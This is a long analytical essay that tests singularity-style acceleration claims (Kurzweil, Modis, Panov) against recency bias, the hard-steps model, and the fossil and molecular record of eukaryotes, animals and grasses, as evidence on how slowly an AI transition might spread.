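The exact date of the telegraph matters little. Panov's list dates it to 1831, which puts the limit in 1866. Using 1844, when Samuel Morse opened his line from Washington to Baltimore, puts the limit in 1882. A Victorian with this list could have concluded that the interval between information revolutions would fall to zero within about forty years.

Adding the telegraph also changes the limits we get today. If the next event is the stored-program computer of 1948, the limit moves earlier, from about 2010 to 1989. If the next event is the rise of digital storage in the mid-1980s, the limit moves later, from about 2057 to 2071.

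A rule that excludes the telegraph because it only transmits information and does not store it would probably exclude the printing press too. Printing made copies of written text cheaper, but it did not introduce a new way of storing information. Without printing, too few cultural events are left to calculate anything.

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. Lanier gave two examples of how easy this is. Plotting Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions can show that space exploration is winding down. Plotting American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle and the movements that followed can show moral progress accelerating toward a singularity in about 1969. Lanier, who was a child then, remembers people feeling that the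 world was on such a course. He thinks the trends in his examples were real, but that each ran into limits or gave way to other processes. In his view, history contains many short bursts of exponential growth that don't form a single curve.

### Recency

Even a chronicler with no curve in mind may produce one, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. Suppose that a chronicler's list includes c/a events per year from a years ago, where c is a constant. A typical year a century ago then gets ten times as many entries as a typical year a thousand years ago. The number of events on the list between the ages a and b, with a the older, is

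c · ln(a/b)

A new event appears each time this number rises by one, so the age of each event is q times the age of the event before it, where q = e^(−1/c). If the first event is A years old, the ages are

A, Aq, Aq², Aq³, …

The intervals between the events are A(1 − q), A(1 − q)q, A(1 − q)q² and so on. They shrink by a constant factor, each being q times the one before, and they add up to A, the time from the first event to when the chronicler writes, so the limit date is always the date of writing.

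For example, if c is about 1.44, q is one half. A chronicler in the year 2000 might then list events that are 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years old, and the series converges on 2000. A chronicler in 1500 who lists events of the same ages gets a series that converges on 1500. Neither series is evidence about whether history is speeding up.

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) derives the same pattern from how people draw timelines. To fit both the distant past and last year on one page, they use a logarithmic scale, on which 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago are equally far apart. If they spread their events evenly across the page, the number of years between one event and the next is proportional to the event's age.

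In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber presents his own list of events, in which the time remaining until 2040 halves at each step. It runs from the spread of modern humans out of Africa, about 40,000 years ago, through agriculture, writing and the steam engine to the Web. But he warns that he may have picked out a pattern that suits him, because he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the series converge. A historian in 1525 could have done the same with printing in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, a series that converges on 1540. Schmidhuber suggests that both individuals and societies may give equal space in memory to stretches of the past that double in length as they recede.

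Modis's list of 27 milestones looks very much like the work of such a chronicler. He took the year 2000 as the present, and Korotayev's best fit puts the limit in 2029. If we keep Korotayev's formula but change 2029 to 2000, nearly all the intervals fit about as well as before, because 29 years make almost no difference to events thousands or millions of years old. Only the last interval, from the events around 1950 to the Internet, fits much worse. The formula now predicts 24 years for it, and Modis has 45. So the choice of 2029 over 2000 rests almost entirely on one interval, which recency can also explain if historians are slow to recognize the milestones of their own time. Panov's own calculation puts the limit even closer to the date of writing. He first presented his list in 2003, and it gave a limit of 2004.

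Critics of Kurzweil's chart noticed the problem soon after his book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum pointed out that the chart stopped about thirty years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should now arrive about a week apart. If each interval is about half the age of the event that starts it, an event from two weeks ago should be followed by another within a week of it.

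Kevin Kelly's Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* argues that the chart would have looked the same at almost any time, so someone drawing it in 1800 would have found a singularity in 1800. This is true only if that person had chosen the events on the list. If they had used Modis's list up to the Industrial Revolution, a true hyperbola would still have pointed to 2029.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid". The chart has logarithmic scales on both axes, and he says that one can extend a straight line into the future only if time is on a linear scale. He meant the chart to show only that change has accelerated in the past. To forecast, he would use other charts, such as one of how long the public took to adopt the telephone, television and mobile phones, though adoption times measure how fast inventions spread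 rather than the interval between them. His reply answers Drum but does not address recency. If a chronicler's memory can produce the pattern without any acceleration, the chart is poor evidence even about the past.

Korotayev's defense relies on the two lists being independent. Of the 30 works Panov consulted for the original version of his list, 18 were by Russian scientists and nine more were Russian translations, while Modis used only sources in English. This makes it very unlikely that one list was copied from the other, or both from a third. Independence doesn't rule out recency, because both men were looking back from about 2000. If recency shapes such lists, two people working separately at the same date should get nearly the same limit. Schmidhuber makes this point about the historians behind Kurzweil's chart, who were all alive at the same time.

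Those historians were also less independent of each other than the chart suggests. Kurzweil presented the combined data as coming from 15 sources. Modis, who had collected the data, explains in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that there were 14 sets, and that the fifteenth "source" was an average of 13 of them. One of the 14 sets was his own guesses, and another had come to him without dates, so he added them. Both relied heavily on the other twelve. Only one set, by the astronomer Carl Sagan, covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the Internet and came with its own dates. Most of the others came from specialists who covered only the period their own field studies, so the milestones in the combined list do not all carry the same weight.

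The close fit is also weak evidence. Korotayev's hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in Modis's list, but the intervals range from 45 years to six billion years. With a range that wide, a curve that was wrong by a factor of two about every interval would still account for about 98% of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

Lists from different periods would be a better test. If a law governs the intervals, lists from 1800 and 2000 should give the same limit. If recency produces the pattern, each should give a limit near its own date. Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 is imaginary, but Henry Adams did calculate limits in 1909. One was only twelve years away, as recency would predict, but the other was close to Korotayev's.

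### Chance and changing environments

None of this explains why the biological transitions came when they did. One answer is luck. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared when the Earth was about five billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. He saw no reason for the pace of evolution to be related to the lifespan of a star. If evolution usually produced intelligent life much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. And it would be an odd coincidence if it usually took about as long as a star lasts.

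Carter concluded that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so on most planets it never appears. Where it does appear, it will probably be late in the star's life. We see a planet where it happened because we could not be anywhere else. Carter attributed the difficulty to a few "hard steps", each expected to take much longer than the time available. The chance of completing n of them within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ.

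Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson later drew a further conclusion, that hard steps should be spread roughly evenly over the time available. To see why, let the window for all n steps last T years. Once the earlier steps are complete, step i has a constant chance λᵢ of happening each year, and λᵢT is much smaller than 1. The probability density for the steps happening at the particular times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ is then approximately

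λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ

The times themselves do not appear in this product. So if we know that all the steps succeeded, every ordered set of times within the window is equally likely. It is as if someone had dropped n points at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 gaps, counting the one before the first point and the one after the last, and each gap has the same expected length:

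T / (n + 1)

In the rare cases where every step succeeds, the expected gaps between steps don't depend on how hard the steps are. Making one step a hundred times harder makes complete success a hundred times less likely but doesn't change the expected gaps when success occurs. The gaps are also equally likely to come in any order, so the model gives no reason to expect them to shrink.

With n hard steps, the last should come, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the window. That is halfway for one step and two thirds for two, which is why Carter first proposed only one or two. Later models suggest that plants on land, and perhaps all life, will die out in one to two billion years, long before the Sun burns out. By those estimates, humans appeared 70–80% of the way through the window, which fits three or four steps better.

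Mills and colleagues compare the model with the five events that writers most often propose as hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The intervals between them average 0.84 billion years. The shortest is 0.5 or 0.6 billion and the longest 1.1 or 1.4 billion, depending on the date for eukaryotes. The intervals are more even than the model predicts. If we cut the same 3.4 billion years into four at random, the shortest interval would average about 0.2 billion years and the longest about 1.75 billion. With only four intervals, the difference could easily be chance, but the intervals certainly don't shrink steadily.

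Only three of these five events are major evolutionary transitions in the strict sense. Mills and colleagues call it a category error to use the list of transitions as a list of hard steps, because a hard step has to be necessary for human existence. Humans could have evolved even if termites had not. The model also explains the timing only of steps that had to succeed for us to exist. No step after us meets that condition, so the model cannot be used to predict how long the next transition should take to begin.

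Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. The main evidence that these events were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer several other explanations for that. One is that some origins may have left no trace. Biologists long thought that eukaryotes had acquired plastids from free-living bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago, but then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar 90–140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

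Even a likely event may happen only once, because the first success can also prevent a second. A new kind of organism may take up all the available space and resources, so that similar organisms arising later cannot compete, or it may destroy the conditions that made its own origin possible. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, and the chemistry that produced the first cells could not have worked in such air.

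Mills and colleagues propose that the Earth itself caused the delays between transitions. The early Earth's surface may have been unfit for eukaryotes and animals as well as for humans, and suitable conditions for each may have arisen one after another over billions of years. Each transition could have followed fairly easily once its conditions were in place. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it. If they are right, the long intervals reflect how slowly the planet changed, and later transitions would come sooner only if the planet happened to change faster.

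### Acceleration in human history

The evidence for acceleration is much stronger for the last few thousand years, because some of it does not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. Modis puts world population at about 150 million at the time of Christ, 700 million in the middle of the 17th century, 1.2 billion in 1850 and 2.5 billion in 1950. This implies average growth of about 0.09% a year in the first period, 0.27% in the second and 0.73% in the third. The early figures are rough, but no plausible error would remove an eightfold increase in the growth rate. Hanson, who tracks population and the use of resources, also finds that growth sped up with the first humans, with farming and with industry.

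Population growth could also explain why cultural milestones come closer together, as Korotayev argues, and Modis's list of 27 fits this well. The interval that includes the time of Christ lasts 997 years, from classical Greece to the aftermath of the fall of Rome. The one that includes 1850 lasts 125 years, from the Industrial Revolution to modern physics. The interval became eight times shorter as population grew eightfold. Recency would also produce shorter intervals, and we can't tell from the list how much each contributed. *Special Present fallacy* guesses that population was the main cause in historical times.

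This explanation applies only to periods when there were people to invent things. It cannot account for the time between the first eukaryotes and the first animals, so if one hyperbola fits both biology and culture, either they share some other cause or the fit is a coincidence. The acceleration in human history is still probably real. It gives some reason to expect new information systems to follow one another faster than they did in antiquity, at least while the number of inventors, human or artificial, keeps growing. But we cannot use it to predict the date of the next transition without a constant factor by which the intervals shrink.

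## The argument from slow spread, and the case of the eukaryotes

The case for a slow takeoff does not require transitions to follow a regular schedule. It starts from what happened after each of them began:

1. Past transitions took a very long time to reach dominance after their onset.
2. The cause of the delay is something that all transitions share.
3. AI is a transition.
4. The onset of the AI transition is recent.
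5. Therefore, AI will take a long time to reach dominance.

The argument depends mostly on statement 2. If each transition had its own obstacle, such as a lack of oxygen, past delays would be a poor guide to AI, which may face none of those obstacles. The conclusion also includes no number, because the argument provides no way to convert a billion years among single-celled organisms into a delay for a technology.

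The usual example for statement 1 is the billion years or so that eukaryotes spent as a minor part of bacterial ecosystems. Robin and colleagues, who describe this delay, think it is too early to predict where AI will lead. Eukaryotes did eventually become dominant. *Proterozoic microfossils continue to provide new insights* (Anderson, Mughal and Wedlake, 2024) estimates that they now make up more than 80% of both known species and biomass. But geologists disagree about when eukaryotes first appeared and when they spread, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

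### How rocks record early eukaryotes

Early eukaryotes were mostly microscopic and had no shells or skeletons. Usually only the tough outer wall of a cell or cyst (a resting stage) survives, often flattened in mudstone. The nucleus hardly ever survives, so paleontologists look instead for cells more than a tenth of a millimeter across whose walls have spines or ornament and a complex layered structure. Size alone is not enough to identify a eukaryote. The microfossil *Navifusa* grew to half a millimeter, but it was probably a bacterium, because it contains what look like the membranes that bacteria use for photosynthesis.

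Such fossils show that eukaryotes existed by a certain date and roughly how many kinds there were. They are a poor guide to how common eukaryotes were, because soft-walled cells could be abundant and leave no fossils. The number of kinds found also depends on the rock. More than three quarters of the known fossil sites from this period are in mudstones, and according to Anderson and colleagues, these mudstones usually contain microfossils only if organic carbon makes up less than 0.5% of their weight. One explanation is that the bacteria that would have eaten the dead cells had too little other food to survive. The variety of fossils increases between 1,000 and 539 million years ago, when mudstones are also unusually low in organic carbon, so better preservation may explain part of the increase.

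Molecular fossils are better evidence of abundance. Eukaryotes have sterols, such as cholesterol, in their membranes. After burial, sterols turn into steranes, which can last for more than a billion years. Many bacteria make different molecules, which turn into hopanes. The ratio of steranes to hopanes in a rock gives a rough measure of how abundant eukaryotes were relative to bacteria. The type of sterane also helps identify its source. *Common origin of sterol biosynthesis points to a feeding strategy shift* explains that animals and multicellular red algae mostly use sterols with 27 carbon atoms, while sterols with 29 are common in green algae and plants.

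Steranes found in old rock did not necessarily come from eukaryotes of the same age. *Sterol methyltransferases in uncultured bacteria complicate eukaryotic biomarker interpretations* points out that some bacteria also make sterols. Younger oil can seep into old rock or get onto a sample in the laboratory. Steranes from 2.7-billion-year-old rocks were considered the oldest known for years, until other researchers traced them to contamination.

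A lack of steranes is also hard to interpret. *Microbial assemblage and palaeoenvironmental reconstruction of the 1.38 Ga Velkerri Formation* describes Australian rocks with plenty of hopanes but no detectable steranes. Heat breaks down both at about the same temperature, so it cannot have destroyed only the steranes. Either eukaryotes were rare there, or other microbes consumed their sterols before burial.

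### When eukaryotes spread

For most of the period between 1.6 billion and 800 million years ago, the fossils hardly change. Lyons, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *Oxygenation, Life, and the Planetary System during Earth's Middle History*, count only 30–40 kinds of eukaryote, many of which lasted for hundreds of millions of years. A single site rarely has more than 10–15. Variety then increases about 800–750 million years ago. The new forms include vase-shaped shells of amoeba-like organisms that probably ate other eukaryotes, and scales that may have protected cells against such predators. The oldest reliable steranes also date from around 800 million years ago.

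Bacteria still produced most of the organic matter in the sea until the Cryogenian period, 720–635 million years ago, when ice twice covered most or all of the planet. *The effects of marine eukaryote evolution on phosphorus, carbon and oxygen cycling* (Lenton and Daines, 2018) reports that steranes from algae first appear between the two glaciations, about 660–640 million years ago, and that the ratio of steranes to hopanes rises at the same time.

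Bacteria seem to have recovered briefly when the second glaciation ended. In *Bisnorgammacerane traces predatory pressure and the persistent rise of algal ecosystems*, van Maldegem, Sansjofre and colleagues (2019) found that in Brazilian rocks formed directly afterward, the ratio starts below 1 and then climbs above 5. This evidence comes from a single region, but green algae seem to have been the main producers in the sea throughout the following period.

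Eukaryotes began to spread rapidly about 800 million years ago, judging by the variety of fossils, and became dominant about 635 million years ago, judging by the traces algae and bacteria left in marine sediments. Measured by biomass, their dominance would come later. Most of today's biomass is in land plants, so eukaryotes may not have made up most living matter until plants had covered the continents, about 200 million years later or more.

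### When eukaryotes began

The date of onset depends partly on what counts as a eukaryote. The crown group consists of the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes and everything descended from it. The stem group consists of extinct lineages that branched off before that ancestor lived, but after its line split from the archaea, its closest living relatives. *Tyrannosaurus*, for example, belongs to the stem group of birds. Stem eukaryotes may have had only some of the features of modern eukaryotic cells.

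Paleontologists can rarely tell from a cell wall which group a fossil belongs to. Anderson and colleagues accept fossils from about 1.65 billion years ago as eukaryotes of some kind, but the oldest that certainly belong to the crown group are about 1.05 billion years old. They include *Bangiomorpha*, a red alga from Arctic Canada.

Recent fossil evidence favors an early date for the last common ancestor. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* (Javaux, 2025) describes Australian fossils from 1.78–1.73 billion years ago, more than 100 million years older than any previous uncontested eukaryotes. Some of the cells reproduced by budding, and some cysts had openings that formed as part of the life cycle. Javaux argues that the crown group must be more than 1.75 billion years old, though the fossils are clearer evidence of complex cells than of membership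 in the crown group.

The best support for a late date comes from molecular fossils. To find out why eukaryotes had apparently left no steranes for hundreds of millions of years, Jochen Brocks and colleagues looked for the remains of protosterols, simpler molecules that modern cells make on the way to finished sterols. *Lost world of complex life* (2023) reports that these remains are common in rocks from at least 1.64 billion to about 800 million years ago. Brocks told Quanta Magazine's *Fossilized Molecules Reveal a Lost World of Ancient Life* that researchers had missed them because they did not know what the remains looked like. The Institut de Chimie de Strasbourg, which publicized the work, describes the organisms that made the protosterols as a mixture of bacteria and stem eukaryotes, with modern eukaryotes appearing only 1,000 to 720 million years ago.

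The protosterols also raise a problem for statement 1. If stem eukaryotes made most of them, eukaryotes were already widespread and abundant during the billion years when they were supposedly minor. Modern eukaryotes would then have started late and replaced a successful older kind. But nobody knows how much of the protosterol came from bacteria, so this is only a possibility.

Biologists can also date the split between two lineages by counting the differences in their genes. This method, called a molecular clock, uses fossils of known age to estimate how fast such differences accumulate. The results vary widely. *The origin of eukaryotes and rise in complexity* (Craig, Kumar and Hedges, 2023) reports that earlier studies dated the critical events to between 2.1 billion and 910 million years ago.

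A more detailed clock study, *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, December 2025), dated duplications in 135 gene families. After a gene duplicates, the two copies diverge much as two species do, so a clock can date the duplication as well. Kay and colleagues concluded that the line leading to eukaryotes separated from the archaea 3.05–2.79 billion years ago. Its cells then developed an internal skeleton, compartments and the beginnings of a nucleus, and acquired mitochondria by about 2.2 billion years ago. The last common ancestor of eukaryotes lived 1.80–1.67 billion years ago, close to the age of Javaux's fossils.

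If these dates are right, the eukaryotic cell took many hundreds of millions of years to assemble, rather than the short time Robin and colleagues suggested. But a gene duplication gives only a maximum age for the new copy's current function, so the features themselves could be much younger. *Eukaryogenesis*, a reply published in February 2026, objects that Kay and colleagues infer a great deal from one type of analysis, and puts the last common ancestor at around two billion years ago.

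The earliest of the recent dates for the origin comes from a study of gene length. In *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025) compared more than 33,000 genomes and concluded that genes have grown longer at a constant percentage rate since the last common ancestor of all life. In bacteria and archaea, almost the whole gene codes for protein, so longer genes mean longer proteins. Once the average gene reaches about 1,500 letters, proteins stop growing, and genes lengthen mainly by adding stretches that do not code for protein but can help control how the cell uses the gene. Muro and colleagues think proteins stopped growing because evolution could no longer easily find longer ones that were useful. They identify the 1,500-letter threshold with the emergence of the eukaryotic cell.

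Their estimates imply a date for the threshold. The average gene starts at 554 letters and grows by 0.101% every million years, so its length after t million years is

554 × e^(0.00101t)

This reaches 1,500 when

t = ln(1,500/554) / 0.00101 ≈ 986

They place the last common ancestor of all life 3.6 billion years ago, so the threshold falls about 2.61 billion years ago. Changing the starting length by 10% would move this date by about 100 million years. The larger uncertainty is whether genes grew at a constant rate for 3.6 billion years. The calculation dates a change in the average gene, not the first nucleus or mitochondrion. If Kay and colleagues are right, mitochondria came about 400 million years later.

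### How long the lag was

The table compares the main candidates for the onset. The third column gives the lag from each onset to the start of rapid spread 800 million years ago, and the last column gives the time to dominance 635 million years ago.

| Onset | Million years ago | Lag (million years) | Time to dominance (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-length threshold (Muro and colleagues) | 2,610 | 1,810 | 1,975 |
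| Mitochondria acquired (Kay and colleagues) | 2,200 | 1,400 | 1,565 |
| Oldest fossils (Javaux) | 1,750 | 950 | 1,115 |
| Fossils accepted by Anderson and colleagues | 1,650 | 850 | 1,015 |
| Oldest certain crown-group fossils | 1,050 | 250 | 415 |

The lag is about seven times as long with the earliest onset as with the latest. The usual figure of a billion years is in the middle of the range and fits an onset at about the time of the oldest fossils. The shortest lag is probably too short, because the first members of a group are unlikely to be the ones we find. But even 250 million years is a very long time, so statement 1 holds for eukaryotes with any of these dates, unless stem eukaryotes were abundant during the supposed lag.

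The table also measures from the first eukaryotes to the time when algae displaced bacteria as the main producers. Algae are eukaryotes with plastids, whose origin Szathmáry counts as a separate transition, so this interval includes the time before algae existed as well as the time they took to spread. The oldest certain alga is *Bangiomorpha*, so algae took at least 415 million years to become dominant. If the possible algae that paleontologists have reported from about 1.63 billion years ago are genuine, algae took about a billion years.

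Most of the delay came before eukaryotes began their rise. The rise itself took about 165 million years if we count from when fossils became more varied, and perhaps only a few tens of millions if we count from the first algal steranes. If eukaryotes are a good model for AI, we should expect a long wait followed by a considerably faster rise, rather than slow, even growth.

Steady growth that was at first undetectable also cannot explain the lag. Growing from one millionth of all biomass to half takes about 19 doublings, which would come about 50 million years apart if spread over a billion years. Many single-celled eukaryotes can divide within days, so something must have kept their numbers down.

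### What held eukaryotes back

The traditional explanation is a lack of oxygen. For most of the billion years before eukaryotes diversified, the air probably held much less oxygen than it does now. Estimates range from 40% of today's level to below 1%. Several chemical signs in rocks, including chromium isotopes, suggest that oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, when the variety of fossils increased. Lyons and colleagues warn that changes among eukaryotes may have caused the rise in oxygen, rather than the reverse. They also note that researchers have often used the first animals as evidence that oxygen rose, so it is circular to use the rise in oxygen to explain the animals.

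Single-celled eukaryotes need very little oxygen. Javaux cites experiments on living microbes which suggest that the ancestor of mitochondria could have breathed at 0.4% of today's oxygen level or far less, and that yeast can make sterols at 0.003%. Large, active animals need much more. So low oxygen could have delayed animals without explaining why single-celled eukaryotes remained rare. It is a particularly weak explanation for the late spread of algae, which produce oxygen themselves.

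A shortage of nutrients, above all phosphorus, could have held back algae more directly. Small cells have more surface area relative to their volume, so they take up scarce nutrients more efficiently. Cyanobacteria, the bacteria that produce oxygen by photosynthesis, are mostly smaller than algae and would have had the advantage in nutrient-poor water. The Cryogenian ice sheets ground up rock, and their meltwater carried phosphorus into the sea, which could have let algae catch up.

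Lenton and Daines are not convinced. Even in the most nutrient-poor parts of today's oceans, eukaryotes that both photosynthesize and eat bacteria compete well with bacteria. Any extra phosphorus from the glaciers would also have been temporary, because the ocean removes a surplus within tens of thousands of years, but algae stayed dominant. Van Maldegem and colleagues take a middle position. They think algae needed the extra nutrients, which had already begun to accumulate during the Cryogenian, but that something else had to end the dominance of cyanobacteria.

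Van Maldegem and colleagues suggest that predation allowed algae to spread. The Brazilian rocks contain large amounts of an unusual molecule, which becomes at least a hundred times scarcer as steranes increase. They interpret it as the decayed remains of ciliates, single-celled eukaryotes that eat bacteria. Ciliates could have made room for algae by eating the established cyanobacteria. The chemistry is uncertain, since nobody has shown why decay would have produced this molecule in particular.

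Lenton and Daines also favor predation, and describe two ways it could have worked. In one, eukaryotes became better at eating bacteria. This kept cyanobacteria from using up the nutrients, so algae could grow, and predators that ate algae soon followed. In the other, small algae had long been present. When predators began to eat them, larger and better-armored algae survived more often. These sank faster and were more likely to leave steranes in the sediment. In that case, algae may have been fairly common long before their steranes appear, and part of the lag would be only a gap in the record.

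Predation as an explanation also has a timing problem. Javaux reports that biologists reconstruct the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes as a small swimming cell that ate bacteria, and finds possible signs of eukaryotes eating each other 1.75 billion years ago. If eukaryotes were already predators then, it is unclear why predation took a billion years to have this effect. Lenton and Daines accept that eating bacteria is an ancient habit but don't explain why it would have been so ineffective before the Cryogenian.

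These explanations can work together, since nutrients could have made the spread of algae possible and predators could have set it off. In each explanation, the obstacle was in the conditions around the new kind of cell, such as the chemistry of the sea or the other organisms living there. This leaves open whether something similar could slow down AI, but no one has found a delay that happens simply because something is a transition.

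### Necessary but not sufficient

Robin and colleagues explain the delay by distinguishing transitions that change organisms from transitions that change whole ecosystems. The origin of eukaryotes changed organisms. They call it a "facilitating" transition, meaning one that was necessary for a later change in ecosystems but not sufficient to cause it. Animals, plants and fungi are all eukaryotes, so the world they created depended on the eukaryotic cell. But eukaryotic cells existed for a long time before that world appeared, so they were not enough to create it.

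Robin and colleagues list several things that were still missing. Sex let useful genes from different lineages combine. Larger genomes provided the raw material for new functions, and better control over genes let cells with the same DNA specialize as different tissues. Complex bodies also needed more oxygen. As evidence that the right conditions had to come first, they point out that complex multicellular bodies evolved at least six times, by different genetic routes and at almost the same time. "Almost the same time" is a loose description, since land plants appeared roughly 100 million years after the first animals.

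What was missing also depends on which effect we measure. Algae took over from bacteria in the sea before large animals appeared. To do so, they needed plastids, and perhaps nutrients and predators, but not complex bodies, since many algae are single cells. Robin and colleagues' list therefore explains the late arrival of animals and plants better than that of algae.

On this account, not all transitions involve a delay. The first cells created an ecosystem directly, though they had no older organisms to displace. Robin and colleagues also give no rule for how long the delay after a facilitating transition lasts, since the missing pieces could arrive soon or never. We can call the origin of eukaryotes facilitating because we know what followed. An observer 1.2 billion years ago would have seen microscopic eukaryotes, a few dozen kinds of which we know from fossils, in a sea full of bacteria.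 The observer could reasonably have taken their origin for one of Szathmáry's limited transitions, which never lead to very much.

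## How long animals, grasses and humans took to dominate

Many groups besides eukaryotes also succeeded long after they originated. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, calls this delay a macroevolutionary lag, a term he and David Bottjer introduced. The lag ends when the group diversifies or becomes ecologically dominant, and Jablonski stresses that these are very different things. Humans, for example, are a single species but have transformed much of the planet.

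Some apparent lags are not real, because the fossil record has gaps and steady exponential growth looks slow at first. However, in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, Erwin (2017) suspects that lags are more common than they look, because paleontologists usually count kinds of organism rather than measure how abundant each kind was. He considers a new group successful if removing it would noticeably change how its ecosystem works.

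### Animals

The oldest unambiguous animal fossils are about 574 million years old. They belong to the Ediacaran fauna, soft-bodied organisms that lived in the sea before the Cambrian period.

Molecular clock studies put the origin of animals earlier, but their estimates differ. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) favors 800–700 million years ago. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives 599–590 million years ago in its main analysis.

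The disagreement is mostly about one assumption that every such clock requires, a maximum age before which animals probably did not exist. Researchers usually take it from rocks that could have preserved animals but contain none. Lole Durbin and colleagues ran the same clock with maximum ages taken from several different rocks.

| Rocks without animal fossils | Maximum age (million years) | Resulting age of animals (million years) |
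|---|---|---|
| Bitter Springs, Australia | 830 | 791 ± 54 |
| Svanbergfjellet, Svalbard | 791 | 772 ± 40 |
| Kwagunt, United States | 751 | 746 ± 27 |
| Weng'an, China | 590 | 590 ± 3 |

Every estimate is within 40 million years of the maximum age set as an input. Carlisle and colleagues set a maximum of 609 million years. Without any genetic data, their molecular clock already gave a range of 610–588 million years, and adding the data narrowed that range without shifting it.

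Lole Durbin and colleagues looked at similar rocks in Mongolia to find out whether a lack of animal fossils at Weng'an means a lack of animals. The Mongolian rocks preserve much the same microfossils in much the same way, and they also contain no definite animals, even though they formed 550–526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. Weng'an is therefore a poor guide to when animals began. This weakens the case for a late origin but doesn't refute it, because Carlisle and colleagues used Weng'an only for groups within the animals and took their maximum age for animals as a whole from another Chinese site.

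Molecular fossils could settle the question without a clock. Rocks between 660 and 540 million years old contain two unusual steranes that may come from sponges. If they do, animals existed at least 75 million years before their first fossils. But other organisms may have made them:

- Cavalier-Smith (2017), in *Vendozoa and selective forces on animal origin and early diversification*, points out that some algae make one of the two in large amounts, and that it becomes abundant at the same time as a sterane attributed to green algae and plants.
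- *Common origin of sterol biosynthesis points to a feeding strategy shift* mentions another group of single-celled eukaryotes as a possible source.
- *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence of sponge evolutionary history* suggests that many of the molecules could be ordinary algal sterols that changed after burial. It finds two more recently identified compounds promising, but not yet good enough to calibrate a clock.

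Cavalier-Smith also notes that one of the supposed sponge molecules is missing from rocks older than about 650 million years, which makes earlier sponges unlikely, though its presence in later rocks does not prove that sponges had appeared. His argument counts against animals originating 800–700 million years ago, unless the first animals were rare or did not yet make the molecule.

Animals remained fairly simple for tens of millions of years after their first fossils. Carlisle and colleagues say that *Charnia* and its relatives had neither muscles nor a nervous system. Burrows that may record the first animal movement are about 565 million years old, and the oldest known relative of jellyfish and corals is about 561 million years old. The Cambrian began 538 million years ago, and mollusks and arrow worms appear within its first six million years or so. Most of the main animal body plans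 existed by about 518 million years ago, the age of the Chengjiang fossils from China.

If the rapid rise of animals began with the Cambrian and ended by the time of the Chengjiang fossils, it took about 20 million years. The lag before it was 36 million years counting from the first fossils, 52–61 million using the dates of Carlisle and colleagues, and 162–262 million using those of Lole Durbin and colleagues. The lag was longer than the rise on all of these dates, but only if the rise began with the Cambrian. If it began with the first Ediacaran fossils, it took 56 million years, and the dates of Carlisle and colleagues leave a lag of only about 20 million.

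The rise of animals may also have been less sudden than it looks. Carlisle and colleagues report that many paleontologists think the early Cambrian is when animals that fossilize easily appeared, not when new body plans did. Using a molecular clock, they estimate that most of the main groups originated in the Cambrian or close to its start, but that the last common ancestor of worms, insects and vertebrates lived 30–40 million years earlier.

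### Multicellular yeast

These dates don't show how long single cells take to become a multicellular organism, but experiments suggest this step can be very quick. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues reported growing ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast in shaken flasks. Once a day they let each flask stand for 45 minutes and used only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to start the next day's culture. Cells that stuck together sank faster, so they were more likely to survive.

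Within 60 days, snowflake-shaped clusters had taken over all ten populations. The clusters formed because daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers after dividing, so the cells in each cluster were closely related. Large clusters reproduced by shedding smaller ones, which had to grow before they could reproduce. In some populations, more cells began to die early. Ratcliff and colleagues argued that the dead cells served as break points, which let a cluster produce more offspring.

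Ratcliff's group kept the experiment going, and in 2023 Ozan Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues reported that after 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations, some clusters were about 20,000 times their original size and visible to the naked eye.

Yeast may have had a head start, because some of its ancestors were probably multicellular. The alga *Chlamydomonas* probably had no such ancestors, but in 2019 Matthew Herron, Ratcliff and colleagues reported that two of five populations exposed to a single-celled predator became multicellular within about 750 generations.

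These experiments show that a first step toward multicellularity can evolve in weeks when selection strongly favors it, but they don't show how long the result would take to spread in the wild. The snowflake yeast took over because the researchers threw away nearly everything that sank slowly, and it has nothing like an animal's organs.

### Grasses

Grasses are not a major evolutionary transition, but the lag between their origin and their dominance is unusually well recorded. Their tissues contain phytoliths, microscopic pieces of silica that survive where leaves and pollen decay. Erwin cites phytoliths from this period as proof that grasses were present but ecologically insignificant, so missing fossils alone can't explain the lag.

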